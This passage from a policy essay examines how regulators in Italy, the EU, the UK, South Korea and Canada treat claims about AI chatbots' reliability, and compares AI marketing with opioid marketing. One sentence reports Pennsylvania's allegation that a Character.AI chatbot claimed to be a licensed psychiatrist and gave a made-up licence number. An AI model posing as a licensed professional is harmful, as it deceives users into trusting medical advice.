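AGCM had to show only that DeepSeek had not told users a fact they ought to have known. It did not need to point to an advertisement or show that a wrong answer had hurt anyone. DeepSeek said it had run no promotional campaigns in Italy beyond posting news on its social media channels, according to AGCM (2025). The American states suing OpenAI, by contrast, have to point to statements about safety and argue over what parents understood by them.

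DeepSeek replied that no developer has managed to eliminate hallucinations and that its notices were sufficient. It nevertheless offered a set of commitments, which AGCM made binding on December 16, 2025:

- A permanent notice in Italian, below the box where users type, tells them always to check the answers because they may be inaccurate.
- Similar notices appear on the sign-up page and inside answers about sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
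- DeepSeek translates its terms of use into Italian.
- It tries to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training its models further and giving them access to current sources.

AGCM closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. If the company ignores its commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches.

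The last commitment is unusual because it concerns the product itself. But the decision sets no target and doesn't require DeepSeek to publish an error rate, so users will find it hard to tell whether the company has kept its promise.

AGCM judged the permanent notice effective because of its wording, language, visibility and link to the terms of use. It cited no test of whether such notices lead people to check more answers, and the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed suggest that general warnings have weak effects. The notices inside medical answers are better placed, since they appear when a mistake could hurt someone, but they don't identify which medical questions DeepSeek tends to get wrong.

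In a second case, the French developer Mistral argued that everybody knows AI systems can hallucinate, and that it had a help page on the subject. AGCM (2026) accepted Mistral's commitments on February 17, 2026 without ruling on this argument. Many users probably do know this, but they can still trust the answer in front of them, much as nearly all the drivers in the AutonoDrive experiment knew that they had to watch the road. This weakens Mistral's defence. It also casts doubt on the remedy, because the notice Mistral agreed to display contains little more than a warning that its chatbot can make mistakes.

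The third case was partly about the function of NOVA AI, which gives customers access to several companies' chatbots through one app. In *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), AGCM announced that NOVA AI would make clear that it doesn't combine or process the chatbots' answers. A customer who thought the app compared several answers before replying would have had a good reason to trust it more than any single chatbot.

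AGCM has since opened a case against Use AI, a similar service, partly over the service's information about hallucinations. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported on November 16, 2026, that the case should end within 270 days.

Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, thinks some of this work falls within its remit. It declined to give AGCM the opinions it had requested on DeepSeek and Mistral, arguing that their chatbots work as search engines and fall under the EU's Digital Services Act. AGCM replied that the chatbots often don't search. When its staff typed "Hi, how are you?" into Google, they got results about a song by Dalida, whereas DeepSeek generated a conversational reply. AGCom has reserved the right to act itself, so a company that has satisfied one Italian regulator could still face action from the other.

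### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 could give buyers information about reliability without a regulator having to prove that anyone was misled. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and emergency medical triage. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions explaining the system's purpose, its limits and when it may perform worse. Article 15 requires those instructions to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

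Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to measure and disclose their systems' accuracy even if they never advertise, whereas sellers in the United States usually have to substantiate an accuracy figure only if they advertise one.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties for stand-alone systems now start in December 2027. The duties for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law start in August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay is meant to allow time to prepare technical standards.

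| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, for new systems | August 2, 2026 |
| The same, for systems already on the market | December 2, 2026 |
| Supply instructions and stated accuracy for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| The same, for safety components in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

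Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the two dates for marking content. The transparency duties already in force require that people be told when something is artificial, but not how often it is wrong, so someone who knows they are talking to a machine may still trust it too much.

Even the later duties will not cover many of the products discussed here. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a recruiter would learn how accurate a hiring tool is, but a rejected applicant might not. A general chatbot that a teenager uses at home is mostly outside the high-risk category. A detector like Workado's would arguably be high-risk if a school bought it to catch cheating in exams, but not if a marketing firm bought it to check advertising copy.

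Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them. In October 2026 the European Commission used the Act to request information from Anthropic and OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the requests followed attacks on websites by the companies' AI agents and concern security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The requests do not appear to cover marketing.

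### The United Kingdom

Since April 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to rule that a company has broken consumer law, fine it and order it to compensate customers. Previously it had to go to court, as White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences* explains. The fine can reach 10% of the company's turnover, according to Travers Smith's *Consumer Law* (2026). British law still prohibits misleading actions and omissions in much the same terms as the EU directive, so the CMA could bring a case like Italy's against DeepSeek, with a much larger possible fine.

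It does not seem to have done so yet. In the first year it opened 14 investigations and sent more than 150 advisory letters, according to Ashurst's *Lessons from the first year of the new consumer enforcement regime*. Its first fine for breaking consumer law was unrelated to AI.

A company that uses the CMA's formal settlement procedure must admit the infringement, as Greenberg Traurig's *UK businesses take note* points out. DeepSeek and Mistral promised to improve their notices but did not admit any infringement. Requiring an admission makes companies less willing to settle, but an admission gives later customers and regulators more to rely on than a promise like that does.

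The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK advertising industry's self-regulatory body, requires advertisers to hold documents that prove an objective claim before they publish it, much as US law requires substantiation. A company that advertises its mole-checking app as "95% accurate" would have to show the ASA the test behind that figure, so the ASA would not have to test the app itself. The ASA can tell the company to withdraw the claim and publish a critical ruling, but it can't fine the company. It can refer companies that refuse to cooperate to Trading Standards, which has legal powers.

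### South Korea and Canada

In November 2025, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission and Consumer Agency announced that they had found 20 suspected cases of AI washing in household appliances. In 19 of them, sellers had said they used AI when the products relied on simple technology such as a temperature sensor. In the other, the seller of a washing machine had not made clear that its "AI" mode worked only with loads of up to three kilograms. The sellers corrected or removed their claims.

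The washing machine case is the closer match for a reliability claim, because the feature existed but the seller left out the conditions under which it worked. The harm was presumably small, since a buyer who overestimates an AI washing mode gets a badly washed load and can see the result.

Canada's Competition Act has a rule unusually well suited to AI accuracy claims. A company may not make a claim about a product's performance unless it has based the claim on an "adequate and proper test", and the company has to prove that it did. If Workado had sold its detector in Canada, the Competition Bureau could have asked the company for a test of the detector on everyday writing, and Workado had none. The Bureau can't impose a penalty itself and must ask the Competition Tribunal or a court for one.

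The best-known Canadian case about trusting a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly answered that passengers could apply after their trip. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline should have taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812.

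The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer itself as the misleading statement, even though Air Canada had not advertised the chatbot as accurate. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, so reliance was easy to prove. The decision does not bind other courts, and it may not apply to a general chatbot that carries a visible warning. But it weakens the argument that customers must check whatever a company's AI tells them.

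### Proof, powers and penalties

The table compares the main rules for a claim about an AI product. Penalties are the legal maximums, not what companies usually pay.

| Rules | Who must prove what | Can the regulator penalise without a court? | Maximum penalty | Must sellers warn about reliability in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, FTC | Seller must have had evidence before making the claim | No | Usually none for a first deception | Only if silence would mislead |
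| EU directive, in Italy | Seller can be made to prove the claim | Yes | €10 million, or more in coordinated cross-border cases | Only if silence would mislead |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider must measure and state accuracy | Depends on the country | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, from December 2027 |
| UK, CMA | CMA must show that the practice is unfair | Yes | 10% of turnover | Only if silence would mislead |
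| Canada | Seller must prove that it tested performance | No | C$10 million or three times the gain, whichever is higher, for a first order | Only if silence would mislead |

American and European rules differ on when a seller must have evidence for a claim. Article 12 of the directive lets an authority demand evidence during a case and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. Unlike the FTC's rule, it doesn't require the seller to have had that evidence when the advertisement ran, so a company that guessed its product's accuracy and later confirmed it with a good test might escape liability. The American rule seems better for dangerous products, because people use them before the seller has tested the claim.

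The penalties differ even more. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €1 billion in the UK, €300 million under the AI Act and ordinarily €10 million in Italy, or 0.1% of its turnover. The directive now requires a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned when several EU countries handle a cross-border case together, but AGCM acted on its own against DeepSeek and Mistral.

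Italy's advantage was speed. Its competition authority, AGCM, opened a case less than three months after DeepSeek released its app and secured binding commitments within nine months of opening it. AGCM got them partly by giving up a ruling on whether failing to warn users about hallucinations breaks the law, so other companies can still argue that it doesn't.

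## How far the opioid comparison holds

Few people have compared the marketing of AI with that of opioids in any detail. The litigator Hayden Miller comes closest. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), Miller argues that suits over chatbots could multiply as the opioid suits did. In 2012 opioids seemed an accepted part of medicine, and courts kept shrinking the class actions over them. By 2017 a federal court was handling 64 combined cases, and plaintiffs have since brought more than 3,000 cases.

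Miller predicts lawsuits but does not show that advertising hurt anyone. The cases Miller discusses concern what chatbots told suicidal or violent users, not what companies advertised. The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) invokes Big Tobacco and Big Pharma to argue for class actions, because he considers individual settlements "chump change" to AI companies. The states suing OpenAI seem to have social media in mind. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) links their suits to Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims echo those against Meta. Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument against the opioid comparison either.

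### The five premises compared

The two industries look most alike on the first premise, that the claim is false, misleading or unsupported. Purdue and Workado both used figures from settings unlike their customers' own, and the customers had little chance of noticing. Sellers in both industries also earn more when more people use the product, and they know about failures that users never hear about.

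Promises are also often, but not always, easier to see than warnings. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI marketing, quotes OpenAI's Karan Singhal as saying that ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional advice" but would remain "a great resource" on law and health. The newsletter describes this as an attempt to shift blame onto users. Singhal put the limit next to the promise, which Purdue failed to do in its 2002 advertisements, but a patient still can't tell from his statement which answers to check.

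The main difference here is that OxyContin had an approved label, which prosecutors could compare with a sales pitch, whereas no regulator approves descriptions of what a general chatbot can do. However, the label also helped protect Purdue, because it included the sentence about reduced abuse.

The second premise, that claims raise trust, has better evidence in AI than in opioids. Experimenters have changed people's beliefs about an AI system by changing its description, while none of the opioid studies measured whether doctors believed the "less than 1%" claim. But advertising is only one source of trust in AI. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI built trust by making ChatGPT agreeable and engaging. If they are right, much of that trust would remain even if the advertising changed.

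Purdue also had to persuade doctors before it could reach patients. Doctors had the training to question Purdue's claims and could refuse to prescribe, a protection that a teenager alone with a chatbot doesn't have. But one persuaded doctor could prescribe to hundreds of patients, and Purdue knew which doctors to visit. Some AI products have similar intermediaries, such as the school officials who chose Evolv's scanners.

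Physical dependence is the biggest difference on the third premise, that trust changes behaviour. People who take opioids for long enough can become ill when they stop, so a single false reassurance can lead to years of use, even after the patient learns the truth. A lawyer who discovers that a chatbot invents cases can start checking them the same day. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that flattery and constant messages can make adolescents emotionally dependent on AI companions. That would be a closer parallel, but the article acknowledges that studies of these harms are only beginning to emerge, and emotional dependence is a different problem from a lawyer's failure to check citations.

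Opioids are also easier to measure than reliance on AI. Miller notes that in 2013 the Drug Enforcement Administration approved a record production quota of about 154 tonnes of oxycodone. Researchers could compare the amounts supplied to different states. Reliance on AI has no equivalent unit, since ten questions about drug doses may be more dangerous than a thousand about recipes.

The comparison is weakest on the fourth premise, that the change in behaviour injures people. Economists have strong evidence that OxyContin and its marketing caused many deaths. The evidence on AI consists of individual cases and a few experiments, and nobody has estimated how many injuries the marketing of AI has caused. The lack of an estimate doesn't show that the number is small. In 2003, GAO found the data on OxyContin abuse too poor to analyse, when overdose deaths were already rising quickly.

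AI regulators have an advantage on the fifth premise, that legal action can reduce the injury. A software company can change a warning or a default setting for all its users almost immediately, whereas Purdue couldn't end a patient's dependence by changing a label, and it couldn't recall every tablet from bathroom cabinets.

### Do wide benefits and changing error rates matter?

Opioids relieve pain, while a general chatbot can help with thousands of tasks. This wider usefulness is a good reason to restrict chatbots less tightly than opioids, but it does little to justify tolerating false claims about them. Accurate advertising would preserve most of the benefit, unless fear of lawsuits stopped companies from publishing accurate claims as well.

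Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence should be the main basis for AI liability, partly because it is flexible enough for general-purpose models and takes more account of their benefits to others. That approach is sensible for disputes about a model's design, but less useful for judging a safety promise to parents, because the chatbot's benefits to other users, such as farmers, don't affect whether the promise is true.

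Falling error rates weaken the comparison on injury. An OxyContin tablet did not become less addictive between 1996 and 2005, whereas an AI product may make half as many errors after a year. Their main effect on deception is to make claims harder to check, because a seller has to repeat its tests as the product changes, and so does a regulator who wants to contradict the seller. An update can also make a model worse at some tasks, so a claim that was accurate in March may overstate the model's abilities by June.

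### What each remedy is meant to change

| Remedy | Meant to change | Main cost | Risk of discouraging useful products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned terms | One specific false belief | Reviewing advertisements and outputs | Low if the list is short |
| Required warnings | How carefully people check | Users' attention | Moderate, since people may reject correct answers |
| Corrective advertising | Beliefs left by an old claim | Designing and policing each campaign | Low to moderate |
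| Evidence filed before promotion | Which claims sellers make | Testing, and staff to read the results | High if approval takes years |
| Disclosure of internal documents | What courts and buyers know | Legal review and lost trade secrets | Moderate, since companies may test less |
| Monitoring | Compliance, and how soon harm comes to light | Staff, data and some privacy | Low |
| Penalties | Whether lying pays | Long litigation | High if the rules are vague |

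### California's ban on implied medical licences

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved that October, is an example of restricting wording in advance. California already prohibited unlicensed people from using terms that imply a health care licence. The new law lets licensing boards enforce those prohibitions against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system, whether the terms appear in an advertisement or in the system itself. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice.

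A board can seek an injunction, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. If a chatbot signed itself "MD" in 10,000 conversations, its developer could face 10,000 violations. The board would not need a consumer survey or an injured patient.

The law covers claims about credentials rather than accuracy. A company could comply and still advertise that its chatbot diagnoses better than most doctors, a claim that might be more dangerous if false. It is also unclear whether the law bans the title "AI doctor".

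The California Medical Association and SEIU California, a union, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 489* (2025). Both may have an interest in limiting competition from software, although the Assembly's 79–0 vote suggests the bill had much wider appeal. Nobody seems to have measured whether the law has changed what patients believe.

Older laws may cover some of the same conduct. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under the state's ordinary medical licensing law. Athni reports that the state alleged a chatbot called "Emilie" claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. If Pennsylvania wins, the main advantage of a law like California's will be that companies know the rule beforehand.

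### Required warnings

In experiments, general warnings about AI errors have had weak effects, while descriptions of specific weaknesses have worked better. One way to apply this finding would be to adapt the "fair balance" rule for drug advertisements. A company that advertises a medical chatbot's accuracy could be required to state the chatbot's known weaknesses in the same place and with similar prominence. This would take little extra work if the company had already tested for those weaknesses, and it would be less likely than a general warning to make people reject good answers.

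### Corrective advertising

Banning a false claim does not change the minds of people who already believe it, so regulators can also make the seller pay for corrective advertising. In the leading case, the FTC ordered the maker of Listerine to state in its advertisements that the mouthwash would not prevent colds or sore throats or make them less severe.

In *Warner-Lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, Judge Wright (1977) upheld the order after asking whether the advertisements had played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief, and whether that belief would linger after they stopped. Wright remarked that if either answer was no, companies might be wasting their advertising budgets.

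The correction had to appear until the company had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, roughly a year's budget. Advertising less would only have postponed the duty. But the court removed the opening words "Contrary to prior advertising", which it considered unnecessary without a clear case of deliberate deception.

Laboratory tests made the Listerine correction look more powerful than it was. *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement With Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, by Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, reports that the average deception score of people who watched the real television correction in a laboratory fell from 8.1 to 3.1. It also reports that surveys of the public after the 18-month campaign found much smaller falls in false beliefs, of 21% by one measure and 11% by another. Viewers at home, unlike people in a laboratory, can ignore the advertisement.

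Delay weakens corrections further. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports an experiment in which corrections reduced average belief in false claims from 3.9 to 1.9 when researchers tested people immediately, but only from 5.1 to 3.8 after a delay. The corrections did not backfire by making the false claims more familiar.

US tobacco companies took eleven years to begin the corrections that a judge ordered in 2006, and they used appeals to weaken the wording. *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation* (Simpson and Burton, 2022) summarises a study, co-written by Burton, that surveyed more than 600 people as the correction campaign began and again seven months later. Only 20% recalled seeing any of the campaign, and it had no measurable effect on beliefs, even among those who did. Many participants already knew that smoking was dangerous, so their beliefs had less room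 to improve.

A later national survey was slightly more encouraging. Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*, found that 46% of adults recalled the messages. Smokers who recalled several had about twice the odds of intending to quit, but were not significantly more likely to have tried. The campaign may not have caused the difference in intention, because smokers who are thinking about quitting may be more likely to notice such messages.

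The FTC seldom orders corrective advertising. *Correcting Corrective Advertising* (Gupta, 2023) attributes this mainly to the work of setting the wording, media, budget and duration for each case and then checking compliance. The agency must also show that the false belief persists. In 1999 the FTC overruled an administrative judge and ordered corrections for Doan's back pain pills. The judge had cited a study showing that beliefs from advertising last no more than six months, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *D.C. Circuit upholds FTC's corrective advertising order*. In his 1999 *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*, Swindle objected that the advertisements had ended in May 1996 and that the evidence of a lasting effect was "extremely weak".

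A federal appeals court upheld the order, relying partly on a consumer survey conducted six months after the advertisements stopped. Swindle's doubt still seems reasonable, because a belief that lasts six months may not last three years. An AI company could make the same argument much sooner, especially if it had since replaced the model.

Corrections might put people off a useful product, but the measured side effects in the Listerine case were modest. Roger Robb, the dissenting judge, objected that the company could not run a truthful advertisement for a breath freshener without mentioning colds. Gurol and Sotnick, in *Does Corrective Advertising Affect the True Claims?*, found that Listerine's true claims still persuaded people when they appeared with the correction. National surveys in Armstrong, Franke and Russ (1982), *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image*, showed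 a small but significant drop in the company's image.

AI companies could deliver corrections more effectively than tobacco companies did, because they can contact their users directly. A 2021 FTC settlement over nonexistent prison phone plans already required notices by email and on the sellers' websites. But a correction about an AI product's error rate should specify the version and date, because the product may change and the correction could become misleading. Listerine's correction would stay true without those details because its formula had not changed since 1879.

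### Evidence, documents and monitoring

Requiring sellers to file evidence before they promote a product could stop false claims before they reach anyone. But Purdue's unfiled 1998 video shows that a filing rule also needs enough staff to enforce it. Requiring full approval would suit software poorly, because software can change every few months. Brookings estimates that it takes about nine years to bring a drug to market and about seven for a medical device.

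An article in Lawfare proposes combining close monitoring before release with lawsuits afterwards. A lighter version would require a company to file a short description of the test behind any reliability figure it advertises for a dangerous use. Companies that advertised no figure would have nothing to file, so some might replace precise figures with vague praise.

Internal documents helped convict Purdue, but most will become public only decades after its false claims. Earlier disclosure would let regulators compare what a company knew with what it told customers. But it could also discourage staff from writing down bad news or running tests that might reveal it. A narrower duty to disclose the results of specified safety tests would reduce that risk.

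Monitoring has to continue after the initial attention fades. Gupta notes that STP, a maker of motor oil additives, paid $888,000 in 1995 for new false claims that breached a 1976 order. The attorneys general of 40 states have told leading AI developers that they must keep monitoring their products after release, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). Companies can do this partly from chat logs, but these contain private conversations, so an outside monitor should usually receive counts or anonymous samples.

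### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the expected cost exceeds the gain:

chance of paying × penalty ÷ (1 + annual discount rate)^years of delay > gain from the claim

If a false claim earns $100 million and the company has a 25% chance of having to pay a penalty, an immediate penalty must exceed $400 million to deter the claim. If the penalty comes 11 years later, about as long as Purdue's first conviction took, and the company discounts future money by 5% a year, the penalty must exceed $684 million. Faster cases can therefore deter as much as larger penalties, and they also stop the claim sooner.

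Large penalties are most likely to discourage useful products when companies can't tell which claims are illegal. A company can easily avoid a penalty for advertising an error rate without a test, but a penalty for calling a chatbot "helpful" is harder to avoid and might lead a cautious company to withdraw features that help people.

### What an early regulator could measure

Nobody seems to have surveyed doctors before and after OxyContin's label changed in 2001 to find out whether they had become more worried about addiction. Prescriptions grew more slowly after the change, but too much else changed at about the same time to tell what effect the label had.

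An AI regulator could have a company issue a correction to randomly chosen users a few weeks before issuing it to everyone else, while both groups used the same version of the product. Comparing how the two groups changed, as economists did with the states, would show the correction's effect.

Nobody would have to invent a false claim for the experiment. A regulator should still not delay a correction if people are in immediate danger.

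To measure beliefs, the company could ask users how many of 100 answers about drug doses they expect to be right, and compare their estimates with the product's accuracy. To measure unchecked errors, experts could find wrong answers in a sample of conversations. The company could then see which users had opened a source or questioned the answer, and ask a sample of users whether they had checked elsewhere.

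This requires a fairly small sample. Suppose a correction reduces the share of errors that go unchecked from 60% to 50%. Researchers would need about 385 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. If the product errs in 2% of uses, experts would have to review roughly 19,000 uses per group to find that many.

Injuries are much harder to measure because they are rarer. If the same correction reduced them from 12 to 10 per million uses, researchers would need about 43 million uses in each group to detect the change. A popular chatbot could reach that number, but its maker would also have to find out who was hurt. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), AI companies do not carefully track or openly report the harm their chatbots do. Chat logs alone would not be enough, because an injury usually happens after the conversation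 ends. With users' consent, researchers could link the logs to hospital records, but they would need to start before the claim changed.
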